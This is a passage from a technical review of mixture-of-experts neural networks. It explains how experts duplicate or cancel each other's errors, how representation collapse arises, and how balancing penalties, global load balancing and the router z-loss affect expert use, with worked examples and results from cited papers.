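Under the likelihood, an expert does well only by producing the whole target. Duplicates are still possible, because two identical experts with weights of 0.3 and 0.2 contribute exactly the same density as one with a weight of 0.5. However, the likelihood rules out experts that are wrong in opposite directions. Suppose the target is 1 and two experts with equal weights output 6 and −4. With a $\sigma$ of 1, each gives the target a density of about four millionths of its maximum, so the loss is high.

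The blend of these two outputs is exactly 1, so the blended loss is zero. That loss permits duplicates and also experts whose errors cancel. For a single-number output, the reason is an identity:

$$(\hat y-y)^2=\sum_i p_i(o_i-y)^2-\sum_i p_i(o_i-\hat y)^2$$

The blend's error equals the experts' average error minus their spread around the blend. Here, that is 25 − 25 = 0. Both terms can grow by the same amount without changing the loss. As Jacobs and colleagues noted, a change in one expert can even reverse the direction in which another should move. This reversal cannot happen when each expert must match the whole target.

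In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) studied the cancelling errors in ensembles, which average several networks without a gate. They compared joint training, which trains the average directly, with training each network separately. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, separate training gave higher test accuracy for all eight kinds of network. Five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1 per cent when trained separately and 62.7 per cent when trained jointly, while five SqueezeNets reached 56.3 and 42.7 per cent. They found that jointly trained networks shifted their outputs in opposite directions, which lowered the training loss but did not carry over to new data.

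Low similarity between the experts of a blended model is therefore weak evidence that they divide the task usefully. A test that removes experts can also mislead. Removing either expert from the example raises the squared error from 0 to 25, so both look essential, although neither has learned a separate part of the task.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes removing the most heavily weighted experts from one layer at a time in OLMoE, which runs eight experts per token. In the tested layers among the first ten, removing seven of the eight raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average (a nat is the unit of a loss based on natural logarithms). In the sixteenth layer, it raised the loss by 0.431 nats. Most active experts in the early layers were therefore dispensable on average, but this doesn't show that they made the same predictions. They may instead have contributed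 little, since removing a single expert moved the token's vector by only 0.004 in the first layer, compared with 0.170 in the sixteenth.

### Experts that receive the same data

Random routing keeps every expert in use but pushes them all towards agreement. Suppose a gate assigns each example by rolling a fair die. The choice carries no information about the example, so every expert learns from the same distribution:

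$$\mathbb E\big[\ell(f_i(x),y)\mid \text{expert } i \text{ selected}\big]=\mathbb E\big[\ell(f_i(x),y)\big]$$

Here $f_i$ is the expert and $\ell$ is its loss. Experts of the same design then have the same best solution, so in the $|x|$ example both lines approach 0.5. Each expert also learns this solution from only half of the data.

*Branch-Train-Merge* (2022) tests random division of the training text with complete language models as the experts. The method trains one model for a while, makes eight copies, trains each copy on a different kind of text, and combines their predictions. For comparison, the paper repeats the procedure with the text divided at random. With 1.3 billion parameters per expert, the average perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) was 14.6 when the text was divided by kind and 18.9 when it was divided at random. A single model trained with the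 same total computation had a perplexity of 16.3.

The likely cause, according to *Branch-Train-Merge*, is that models trained on random portions of the data make correlated errors, though the comparison does not measure the correlation. These models also don't differ in subject matter, so weighting the experts cannot exploit such differences. *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (Gururangan, Li and colleagues, 2023) grouped related documents automatically instead of using human labels, and also found that meaningful clusters were key to the gains.

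Early in training, a learned router's choices can be nearly as uninformative as random ones. Omi and colleagues found that most redundancy in their language models arose then, while the token vectors were changing quickly and the routing was unstable. When the router's scores are almost equal, a slight change in a token's vector can send it to a different expert, so many experts see similar tokens. Omi and colleagues argue that the standard balancing penalty makes this worse by favouring near-equal scores. However, the overlap they measured was slight.

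Experts' predictions still agree to some extent even when the gate divides the data perfectly, because different parts of a task have things in common. Adding 100 to every target in the $|x|$ example makes the ideal experts' outputs $100+x$ and $100-x$, which are nearly equal in relative terms. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to explain shared experts, which some language models run on every token alongside the selected ones. A shared expert can learn the common part once (here, the 100), so the others need to learn only what differs ($x$ and $-x$).

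### More experts than the data need

Surplus experts can become duplicates even when training finds the best possible fit. Nguyen, Nguyen and Ho (2023), in *Demystifying Softmax Gating Function in Gaussian Mixture of Experts*, assume that a mixture of linear experts with Gaussian noise and a softmax gate generated the data. They fit a mixture with more experts than the true one by maximum likelihood. As the number of examples $n$ grows, each surplus expert must either duplicate a true expert or lose its weight.

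Duplication makes the parameters much harder to estimate. The table shows how fast the errors shrink and how much more data it takes to halve the slowest-shrinking error.

| Fitted experts per true expert | Gate slopes, expert intercepts | Expert slopes, variances | Data needed to halve the slowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
| 2 | $n^{-1/8}$ | $n^{-1/4}$ | 256 times |
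| 3 | $n^{-1/12}$ | $n^{-1/6}$ | 4,096 times |

A simple case shows where the eighth root comes from. Let one true expert have mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, and let two fitted experts with equal weights have means $\mu-h$ and $\mu+h$. The pair has the right mean for any $h$, and it also has the right variance if each expert's variance is set to $v-h^2$. The remaining difference in the density is only of order $h^4$. The data determine the density to within about $n^{-1/2}$, so they determine the variances to within about $n^{-1/4}$ and $h$ to within about $n^{-1/8}$. With a million examples, $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.001 but $n^{-1/8}$ is 0.18. Two fitted experts can therefore look distinct when both are estimates of the same true one.

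The fitted density, which gives the model's predictions, approaches the true one at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, with or without surplus experts. In this theory, duplication mainly makes individual experts harder to interpret. Nguyen, Nguyen and Ho advise against using many more experts than the data need, and suggest merging experts with similar parameters and removing those with small weights.

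The problem can be worse in classification. *A General Theory for Softmax Gating Multinomial Logistic Mixture of Experts* (Nguyen, Akbarian and colleagues, 2024) shows that errors in estimating duplicated experts ordinarily shrink at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$. If one true expert ignores the input, the errors can shrink more slowly than any power of $1/n$. A small change in the gate's slope then has the same effect as a small change in the expert's slope, so the two are hard to tell apart from the data. Transforming the input before it reaches the gate removes this overlap.

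When a new expert is added to a pretrained one with the same functional form, the new expert can converge to the old one. *Improving Minimax Estimation Rates for Contaminated Mixture of Multinomial Logistic Experts* (2026) points out that the mixture then reduces to the pretrained model, whatever the gate does.

These results apply only loosely to large language models. He et al. note that most such theory assumes the target belongs to the family of mixtures being fitted, whereas large models have far more parameters than they need and usually do not match the process that generated the data. Maximum likelihood theory also assumes that training finds the best fit, so it does not cover training that stalls near the symmetric trap.

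### Representation collapse

Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts*, identified a different kind of convergence, in the token vectors that enter a sparse layer. The router has a learned vector $e_j$ for each expert, called its embedding, and scores a token's vector $h$ by the product $h\cdot e_j$. With top-1 routing, the layer adds the chosen expert's weighted output to the token's vector:

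$$h'=h+g_k\,E_k(h)$$

One part of the gradient reaches $h$ through the vector itself and the expert's output. The other part comes through the gate weight $g_k$ and equals

$$\sum_j c_j e_j,\qquad c_j=g_k(\delta_{kj}-g_j)\,\big(E_k(h)\cdot\nabla_{h'}C\big),$$

where $C$ is the loss and $\delta_{kj}$ is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the others. If the chosen expert's output lowers the loss, this part pulls the token towards that expert's embedding and away from the others.

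Chi and colleagues warned that token vectors could collapse into the space spanned by the expert embeddings, and that tokens routed to the same expert would become more alike. With 32 experts, that space has at most 32 dimensions, while the token vectors in their model had 768. Their derivation shows a pull toward the smaller space but not a full collapse, because the first part of the gradient can point in any of the 768 dimensions. It also does not show that the experts' outputs become similar.

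Chi and colleagues project each token's vector into a smaller space, with half as many dimensions as there are experts, and scale both the projected vector and the expert embeddings to length one. The routing score is then the cosine of the angle between them, so an expert cannot get a higher score just by having a longer embedding. They call this routing on a hypersphere, since vectors of length one lie on a sphere. They tested it in a 12-layer model trained on text in 94 languages and averaged the model's scores over seven language-understanding tasks.

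| Model | Perplexity | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 23.51 | 61.4 |
| 32 experts, standard router | 19.02 | 63.8 |
| 32 experts, hypersphere router | 18.72 | 65.3 |

To track collapse, they measured the ratio of the spread of token vectors within groups to the spread between groups. This ratio fell during training with the standard router and rose with theirs. The new router also switched tokens between experts less often, so the higher scores may be partly due to steadier routing. In a further test on a language-inference task, the benefit evidently depended on combining the projection and the scaling. Accuracy was 72.2 per cent with both, 71.6 with neither, and 71.5 or 71.4 with only one.

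Later papers have broadened the term "representation collapse". *On the Role of Discrete Representation in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Do, Pham and colleagues, 2024) applies it both to gates that use few experts and to experts that converge to similar representations, and credits Chi and colleagues with identifying the second problem. *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) groups representation collapse with high similarity between experts as reasons to penalise similar outputs. Collapsed token representations and similar experts are different conditions, because token vectors can crowd together while the experts compute different functions of them, and identical experts can receive widely spread token vectors.

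Nguyen, Akbarian and colleagues (2024) proved in *Statistical Advantages of Perturbing Cosine Router in Mixture of Experts* that, with a cosine router, the error in estimating the experts can shrink as slowly as a power of $1/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. With a standard router, the worst-case rate is $n^{-1/4}$ for experts that are small ReLU networks. The cosine router can be slower because changing the length of an expert's embedding leaves its cosine score unchanged. Adding small positive constants to the lengths in the denominator restores the $n^{-1/4}$ rate. The slow rate may not apply to the router used by Chi and colleagues, because they held the embedding lengths fixed during training and the proof does not.

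## How do penalties on uneven use work, and how well?

A balancing penalty is a term added to the prediction loss, multiplied by a coefficient, that grows when the gate favours some experts over others. The common penalties depend only on the gate's weights and on how many tokens each expert receives, so they act on underuse but do not compare what the experts predict. They differ mainly in how strongly they push the gate back towards an expert it has almost stopped using.

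### Importance and load

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, replaced the hard cap of Eigen and colleagues with two penalties. They define an expert's importance as the sum of its gate weights over a batch. The importance loss is the squared coefficient of variation of these sums, multiplied by a coefficient $w$. In terms of the average gate weights $\bar p_i$, it is

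$$L_{\text{importance}}=w\left(n\sum_i \bar p_i^{\,2}-1\right)=w\left(\frac{n}{n_{\text{eff}}}-1\right),$$

so minimising it maximises the effective number of experts. For average weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05, the squares sum to 0.425 and the loss is $0.7w$.

Equal importance does not guarantee equal work. An expert that processes 100 tokens with a weight of 0.9 has the same importance as one that processes 900 tokens with a weight of 0.1. The load loss therefore applies the same squared coefficient of variation to the number of tokens that each expert receives. That number changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so Shazeer and colleagues estimate it smoothly. Their gate adds random noise to every score before it selects the top $k$, and the estimate is the chance that an expert would make the selection if its own noise were drawn again:

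$$\text{Load}_i=\sum_{x}\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_i(x)-\tau_i(x)}{\sigma_i(x)}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the score without noise, $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest noisy score among the other experts, $\sigma_i$ is the size of the noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

They tested both losses in a language model with 256 experts, four of them active per word. *Routers in Vision Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes the same losses for image models.

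| Importance coefficient | Load coefficient | Test perplexity | Coefficient of variation of load | Busiest expert's load, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39.8 | 3.01 | 17.80 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 35.6 | 0.17 | 1.47 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 35.7 | 0.04 | 1.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 35.7 | 0.11 | 1.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 35.6 | 0.05 | 1.14 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 35.7 | 0.02 | 1.07 |

Either loss was enough on its own, and changing the coefficients a hundredfold barely affected perplexity. The coefficient of variation of 3.01 in the first row corresponds to about 25 effective experts out of 256. A balanced model with 32 experts and the same computation per word reached a perplexity of 39.7, almost the same as this unbalanced model with 256, so the unused experts in the larger model were a real loss of capacity.

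### The Switch loss

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, use a single penalty that combines tokens and weights. If $q_i$ is the share of tokens that the layer sends to expert $i$, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{Switch}}=\alpha\,n\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,\bar p_i .$$

Suppose four experts have load shares of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and average weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05. The products are 0.42, 0.04, 0.015 and 0, which sum to 0.475. Without the coefficient $\alpha$, the penalty is four times this sum, or 1.9, compared with 1 when the experts are used evenly.

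The loss can fall slightly below 1, its value under even use, although Fedus and colleagues describe even use as the minimum. Suppose there are two experts, 40 per cent of tokens have weights of 1 and 0, and the rest have weights of 0.49 and 0.51. The load shares are 0.4 and 0.6, the average weights are 0.69 and 0.31, and the loss is 0.92. For top-$k$ routing, Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, count every token once for each expert that receives it, so the shares sum to $k$ and even use gives a loss of $k$ instead of 1. Coefficients from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

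Balance mattered in practice in these models because each expert could process only a fixed number of tokens. With four experts and a capacity 25 per cent above an equal share, each could process at most 31 per cent of the tokens. If the router sent 70 per cent to one expert, 39 per cent of all tokens would exceed its capacity and pass to the next layer unprocessed. With the penalty, Fedus and colleagues typically lost less than 1 per cent of tokens this way. They tried coefficients from 0.1 to 0.00001 and settled on 0.01. The Kempner Institute's *Aux loss and balancing*, a guide to its training software, also gives 0.01 as typical. It warns that 0.1 makes the router too uniform to specialise, and that 0.001 risks collapse in long runs.

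### Why an idle expert rises slowly

The load shares change in jumps, so training treats them as constants, and the gradient passes only through the average weights. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\bar p_i$ is $\alpha n q_i$, which in the example is 2.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0 times $\alpha$. The zero belongs to the idle expert, so the loss does not directly reward giving it more weight. Its weight rises only because the softmax weights must add up to one, so when the penalty lowers the weights of busy experts, the idle expert gets part of what they lose.

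The same effect appears in the scores. For a token with gate weights $p_i$, gradient descent changes expert $i$'s score in proportion to

$$p_i\Big(\sum_j q_j p_j-q_i\Big).$$

If the token's weights equal the averages in the example, the four changes are −0.135, +0.055, +0.056 and +0.024. The idle expert needs the largest rise but gets the smallest, because each change is multiplied by the expert's own weight. At a weight of 0.001, the rise would be about one-fiftieth as large. An idle expert therefore recovers slowly under the Switch loss for the same reason as under the mixture likelihood.

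The load loss of Shazeer and colleagues directly pushes up an idle expert's score. A higher score raises that expert's estimated load, which lowers the loss even if the other scores stay the same. This push also weakens as the score falls further below the selection threshold. At three noise widths below, the slope of $\Phi$ is about a ninetieth of its value at the threshold. Their importance loss cannot help an expert outside the top $k$, because the gate sets its weight to exactly zero before the loss is computed.

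### Entropy and divergence from uniform use

Training can also reward the entropy of the average weights, $H(\bar p)$, which is the earlier $H_u$ measured with natural logarithms. It can minimise $-H(\bar p)$, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the average weights and equal ones. Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Experts*, point out that the two differ only by a constant:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\text{uniform})=\sum_i\bar p_i\log\frac{\bar p_i}{1/n}=\log n-H(\bar p)$$

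They therefore have identical gradients. The next table compares the penalties for the same four experts, assuming every loss uses the full softmax weights. The last column rescales the score changes so that the busiest expert's change is −1.

| Penalty, without its coefficient | Value in the example | Value for even use | Relative changes in the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance, $n\sum_i\bar p_i^{\,2}-1$ | 0.70 | 0 | −1, 0.43, 0.39, 0.18 |
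| Switch, $n\sum_i q_i\bar p_i$ | 1.90 | 1 | −1, 0.41, 0.42, 0.18 |
| Divergence from uniform, $\log n-H(\bar p)$ | 0.32 | 0 | −1, 0.33, 0.38, 0.29 |

The divergence raises the least-used expert's weight more, because the logarithm of its average weight is large and negative. However, entropy and divergence both ignore the loads. Suppose a gate gives every token weights of 0.251, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.249, and the layer runs only the top expert. The first expert then processes every token, yet the entropy is almost at its maximum and its gradient is almost zero. The Switch loss is also close to its even-use value, at 1.004, but its gradient is large because the first expert's load share is 1, so it would quickly lower that expert's score. Anyone who monitors training through the value of the Switch loss could therefore miss the collapse.

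### Even over the batch, selective for each input

All of these penalties use averages over many inputs. The importance loss and the entropy penalty therefore cannot distinguish a gate that sends each of several equally common kinds of input to its own expert from one that gives all experts equal weight on every input. $H_u$ is high for both gates. Only $H_s$, the entropy computed for each input and then averaged, differs between them, and it is lower for the first gate.

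Balanced routing can still be uninformative in practice. In *Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts* (2021), the balancing loss cut the load imbalance of two Switch Transformers from around 10 per cent to less than 0.4 per cent. However, the routers' average confidence was only about 0.60 when routing whole sentences and 0.55 when routing tokens, and the paper concludes that both were still routing essentially at random.

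Sparse routing, where different inputs need different experts, calls for high $H_u$ and low $H_s$. Nabian and Choudhry rewarded entropy separately for each input when blending three aerodynamics models, but this pushes $H_s$ up. Rewarding low entropy for each input can leave experts unused, because a gate that always picks the same expert has the lowest possible entropy on every input. Molodtsov and colleagues combine the two aims. One of their terms, $-\lambda\sum_i p_i(x)^2$, rewards concentrated weights for each token, while a balancing loss keeps the experts in use. Their 7-billion-parameter model had 5.6 per cent lower perplexity than OLMoE-7B after training on 58 billion tokens, but that comparison covers their whole method, which also divides the experts into groups and balances the groups.

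### Small tests on images

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested whether a gate that neglects experts has found a good solution or is stuck in a poor one. They started with the five-expert mixture that used only three experts on handwritten digits. They also trained a six-expert mixture on six kinds of clothing and six digits together. One of its experts handled both clothes and digits, although the two sets of images look quite different.

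They then built a better division by hand. They trained each of five experts on one pair of digits (0 and 7, 1 and 9, 2 and 4, 3 and 8, 5 and 6), froze the experts, and trained a gate to choose among them. The gate learned to pick the right expert for each digit. They then froze this gate and trained new experts under it, and for comparison did the same with a gate from ordinary joint training. The errors and losses below are averages over five runs.

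| Data | Frozen gate from | Training loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Joint training | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Digits | Hand-made division | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Clothes and digits | Joint training | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Clothes and digits | Hand-made division | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The lower training loss is the most important result because it means that the hand-made division is better by the training objective itself, and joint training failed to find it. The experiment does not separate the effect of a sensible division from the effect of using all the experts. A gate that divided the digits evenly but arbitrarily between five experts would have helped to distinguish the two effects.

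Krishnamurthy and colleagues wanted a penalty that spreads inputs according to their content, without demanding equal use. For each pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$ in a batch, they compute

$$S=\frac{\beta_s}{n}\sum_e p_e(x)\,p_e(x')\,\|x-x'\|^2,\qquad D=\frac{\beta_d}{n^2-n}\sum_{e\neq e'}p_e(x)\,p_{e'}(x')\,\|x-x'\|^2,$$

and add the average of $S-D$ to the loss. $S$ is large when dissimilar inputs go to the same expert, and $D$ is large when they go to different ones. With two experts and a gate that chooses just one per input, separating two inputs lowers their contribution from $\beta_s\|x-x'\|^2/2$ to $-\beta_d\|x-x'\|^2/2$. This gain is large for very different images and close to zero for near-duplicates. The penalty is therefore a balancing rule only indirectly: it discourages collapse because a collapsed gate puts dissimilar inputs together.

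They compared this similarity penalty with the importance loss, using two kinds of gate. The ordinary gate uses only the input. The "attentive" gate also uses each expert's internal response to it, so every expert must run before any is selected. The table gives their results for CIFAR-100 with 20 experts. Each error comes from the run with the lowest training error, and the ± figure is the standard deviation over five runs.

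| Gate | Penalty | Test error | $H_u$ (maximum 4.32 bits) | $H_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.460 ± 0.010 | 1.02 | 0.31 |
| Ordinary | Importance | 0.483 ± 0.007 | 3.98 | 1.14 |
| Ordinary | Similarity | 0.457 ± 0.012 | 1.28 | 0.38 |
| Attentive | None | 0.450 ± 0.006 | 2.18 | 0.46 |
| Attentive | Importance | 0.447 ± 0.005 | 4.14 | 1.04 |
| Attentive | Similarity | 0.451 ± 0.016 | 3.36 | 0.77 |

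With the ordinary gate, the importance loss worked as designed, raising use from the equivalent of two evenly used experts to about sixteen. But the test error rose from 0.460 to 0.483, more than the spread between runs. A shortage of data may have contributed, since sixteen experts sharing 50,000 training images get about 3,000 each, while two get 25,000 each. It cannot explain the whole rise, because the attentive gate spread its weight even more evenly with no rise in error. The harm probably depended on how usefully the gate could divide the images among the experts when the penalty forced it to use more of them.

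The test also used a strong form of the penalty. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.2 to 1.0 and did not square the coefficient of variation in their formula. Squaring it would have made the penalty's push toward balance weaken as use became more even. A milder penalty might have done less harm.

On the easier data sets, the importance loss did not increase the error, which went from 0.038 to 0.032 on handwritten digits and from 0.104 to 0.103 on clothing. Both changes were within the spread between runs. The similarity penalty gave errors of 0.029 on digits and 0.095 on clothing. When the digit mixture had 15 experts, the importance loss put all of them to use, while the similarity penalty left some idle, which is useful if the aim is to find out how many experts the task needs.

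The attentive gate runs every expert, which removes the saving in computation that sparse mixtures offer. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore transferred its trained experts to a model with an ordinary gate. Their claim that this causes no loss of performance holds for the digits and clothing but not for CIFAR-100, where the error rose from 0.447 to 0.531 for the version trained with the importance loss and from 0.451 to 0.482 for the one trained with the similarity penalty.

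### A comparison under adversarial training

Pavlitska and colleagues compared balancing losses in image classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors. They replaced parts of the standard networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with sparse layers and trained the modified networks on CIFAR-100, both normally and on attacked images.

In a layer with eight experts, the Switch loss failed to prevent collapse under normal or adversarial training, and most inputs went to very few experts. The entropy loss kept several experts active, particularly under adversarial training. To check what the experts had learned, Pavlitska and colleagues switched off the gate and sent every test image to a single expert. In normally trained models with the Switch loss, at least one expert alone was as accurate as the whole model. With the entropy loss, no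 single expert was, as one would expect if the experts had divided the images between them.

Models trained with the entropy loss were also more accurate under attack in nearly all configurations. But some individual experts from the collapsed models did better than the full models they came from. In models with 4 and 16 experts, the best of these reached about 25 per cent accuracy under attack, up to 7.5 percentage points above the ordinary ResNet-18. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that these experts benefited from receiving most of the adversarial training. When models were trained normally and tested without attacks, none of the mixtures clearly beat the ordinary network, so balanced use brought little benefit.

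The ranking of the losses may not be reliable. Pavlitska and colleagues also report that the divergence loss performed better than the entropy loss under normal training but worse under adversarial training. Yet they derive the same gradient for both losses, so with equal coefficients any difference must come from random variation or implementation details. The paper does not state the coefficients. The same factors could account for part of the gap between the entropy and Switch losses. The collapse is harder to dismiss, but it may only mean that the Switch loss had too small a coefficient for this network.

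### Which tokens should the gate balance over?

In large language models, a penalty's effect also depends on the set of tokens used to compute it. Training spreads each batch over many chips, and each chip processes a micro-batch of only a few sequences at a time. Common training software computes the Switch loss within each micro-batch and averages the results. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that computing the loss this way prevents experts from specialising by subject.

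Suppose a layer has four experts, and each of four chips holds one kind of text: computer code, mathematics, news or fiction. If the gate sends each kind to its own expert with full weight, each chip's text all goes to one expert. The loss computed separately on each chip is then 4, the highest possible value. Computed over all four chips together, the loss is 1, which carries no excess penalty, because the combined load is perfectly even.

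Qiu and colleagues compute the load shares over the whole batch. Only these shares need to travel between chips, because with $G$ chips the global loss is

$$L_{\text{global}}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}n\sum_i \bar q_i\,\bar p_i^{(g)},$$

where $\bar q_i$ is the load share over all chips and $\bar p_i^{(g)}$ is the average weight on chip $g$. When there are too few chips to hold the whole batch at once, a running count of the loads approximates the global share.

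| Model size (total parameters) | Training tokens | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | Score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 | 41.6 → 43.5 |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 | 49.0 → 49.8 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 60.0 → 60.8 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 → 128 | 5.862 → 5.779 | 55.0 → 57.3 |

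Perplexity fell in every comparison, and also when adjustable biases replaced the penalty. Balancing expert use across eight sequences instead of two lowered the smallest model's perplexity by 0.117. Running six experts per token instead of four lowered it by 0.107 and took more computation.

A larger set of tokens also gives less noisy load shares, which could have caused the improvement. To test this, Qiu and colleagues computed the shares from a random sample of the whole batch, the same size as one micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost as low as with the full batch. The gain therefore came from the variety of the text, not the number of tokens. Weakening the local penalty instead left perplexity higher, at 8.154 with half the original coefficient and 8.159 with an eighth.

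The number of sequences over which expert use was balanced mattered most at the start of training. A model balanced over two sequences throughout training had a perplexity of 7.383, compared with 7.199 for one balanced over 512. Switching from two to 512 after a tenth of the training gave 7.283, so the early constraint had a lasting effect. Qiu and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that routing settles early in training.

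Global balancing also made the use of experts differ more by subject. With local balancing, no expert received more than 15 per cent of the tokens in code, mathematics or English literature. With global balancing, many experts received more than 20 per cent of the mathematics tokens. These figures do not measure what the experts compute, but the lower perplexity suggests that the new division was useful.

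Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) offer a possible explanation that involves the token vectors as well as the router. The router's scores are a linear function of these vectors, so tokens with similar vectors go to similar experts. If all the token vectors in a batch share a component, it raises the same experts' scores for every token. Wang and colleagues proved that the balancing loss suppresses these components. In a micro-batch that contains only code, the shared component may be the information that identifies the text as code.

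Global balancing slows training, because individual chips can be unevenly loaded even when the whole batch is balanced. In the 43-billion-parameter model, each training step took 1.64 seconds instead of 1.55. Adding back a local penalty at 1 per cent of the global coefficient cut this to 1.59 seconds and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795. According to Li's survey, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 relies on global balancing and has no shared expert, so commonly needed abilities have to form in the routed experts.

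### The router z-loss is not a balancing penalty

Many sparse models add another term, the router z-loss, which penalises large gate scores. For $T$ tokens it is

$$L_z=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\log\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{s_j(x_t)}\Big)^2 .$$

*ST-MoE* (2022) introduced the router z-loss, which penalises large router scores, to reduce rounding errors. Chips often store numbers in a 16-bit format that is coarse for large values, and the softmax turns small differences in scores into large differences in weight. If ten experts score 128 and another scores 128.5, the last should get a weight of 0.142. The format rounds 128.5 to 128, so the weight becomes 0.091. The penalty keeps scores smaller, which makes the rounding errors smaller too.

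The z-loss does not measure how evenly a model uses its experts. If a gate's four scores are the logarithms of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 for every token, their exponentials sum to one and the z-loss is zero, although the first expert gets nearly all the weight. If all four scores are zero, use is perfectly even but the z-loss is 1.92. This is because adding the same constant to every score changes the z-loss but not the softmax weights, as Kim (2026) explains in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*. The gradient for score $s_i$ is $2p_i\log\sum_j e^{s_j}$, where $p_i$ is the expert's softmax weight. The z-loss therefore acts most strongly on the score of the expert with the most weight, lowering it if the sum exceeds one and raising it if the sum is below one. As a side effect, this can make expert use more or less even.

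The first evidence that the z-loss helps was suggestive. In *ST-MoE*, four of six training runs were stable without the z-loss, compared with three of three with a coefficient of 0.001. If each run had a two-in-three chance of being stable regardless, all three would be stable about 30 per cent of the time. The z-loss did not reduce quality, whereas the other stabilising methods in the study did. *OLMoE* (2024) later reported fewer loss spikes, a lower final loss and better task scores with the same coefficient, though training was about 2 per cent slower.

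Li, Jin and colleagues question the use of z-loss as a balancing tool, based on 2026 experiments with models of about 50 billion parameters, 512 experts per layer and eight active per token. They report that large z-loss coefficients caused experts in the last layer to collapse but helped those in the first layers become more distinct. A coefficient that is safe in one model may not be in another. With all scores at zero, the total downward push on them is proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of experts, so it starts out 1.8 times as strong with 512 experts as with the 32 in *ST-MoE*.

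Li and colleagues also found different problems at the two ends of the network in a run with only a sequence-level balancing penalty and no z-loss. The early routers scored the experts they selected only slightly higher than those they passed over, while in later layers a minority of experts took most of the weight. Token counts can hide this concentration. If every token goes to the same two experts with weights of 0.95 and 0.05, their loads are equal, but one contributes 19 times as much weight. Li and colleagues therefore compare the busiest expert with the average by both tokens received and total weight. These measures are new forms of Shazeer and colleagues' load and importance. The Switch loss replaced that pair with a single term, which does not separately control the weights of the selected experts.

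Balancing tokens and weights across experts does not guarantee that the experts contribute anything. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 60 and 180 billion parameters with 768 experts per layer, using bias-based balancing. In the lower layers, the experts' internal weights shrank to less than a tenth of their initial size, while the prediction loss and load measures looked healthy. Removing every routed expert from an affected layer barely changed the model's quality. The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight updates, was part of the cause. When the gradients were tiny, it kept shrinking the weights but hardly updated them otherwise. Changing its settings restored the size of the weights but did not improve task performance to match. An extra objective, used for the first 4,000 of 135,000 steps, was more effective. It trained the first expert layer of the 180-billion-parameter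 model to predict the next token itself, which prevented the collapse, improved the load balance and raised the MMLU score by 2.8 points.

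## Can use be balanced without adding a penalty to the loss?

Changing how a layer selects experts can also balance their use, without changing the loss. Some selection rules fix the number of tokens each expert receives, and others correct an imbalance after it appears. The right rule depends on why balance is wanted, because using hardware efficiently and learning well require different kinds of balance.

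### Balance for the hardware and balance for learning

According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), uneven use harms both training efficiency and model quality. These harms can occur separately. Suppose two experts sit on different chips, and one gets every token in odd-numbered steps while the other does in even-numbered steps. Over a thousand steps both experts get the same amount of training, but one of the chips is idle in every step. Efficient hardware use therefore requires balance within each step, while learning requires only that each expert gets enough suitable tokens over many steps.

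One way to balance work across chips is to divide the experts into groups, one per chip, and select a fixed number from each group. Every chip then does the same amount of work, even if one expert in each group does all of it. Molodtsov and colleagues point out that this limits the possible combinations of experts. Selecting one expert from each of four groups of four allows 256 combinations, compared with 1,820 for a free choice of four experts from 16. They also warn that experts in different groups may learn the same functions, because the groups train on similar tokens.

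### Noise and capacity limits

Shazeer and colleagues' gate adds Gaussian noise to its scores and learns how large that noise should be, as *Every Expert Matters* (2025) describes. The noise sometimes leads the layer to select an expert whose score is slightly too low, and that expert gets a gradient it would otherwise miss. If the noise on each of two scores has a standard deviation of 1, an expert that trails by 0.5 ends up with the higher score 36 per cent of the time. This falls to 1.7 per cent for an expert that trails by 3 and 0.02 per cent for one that trails by 5.

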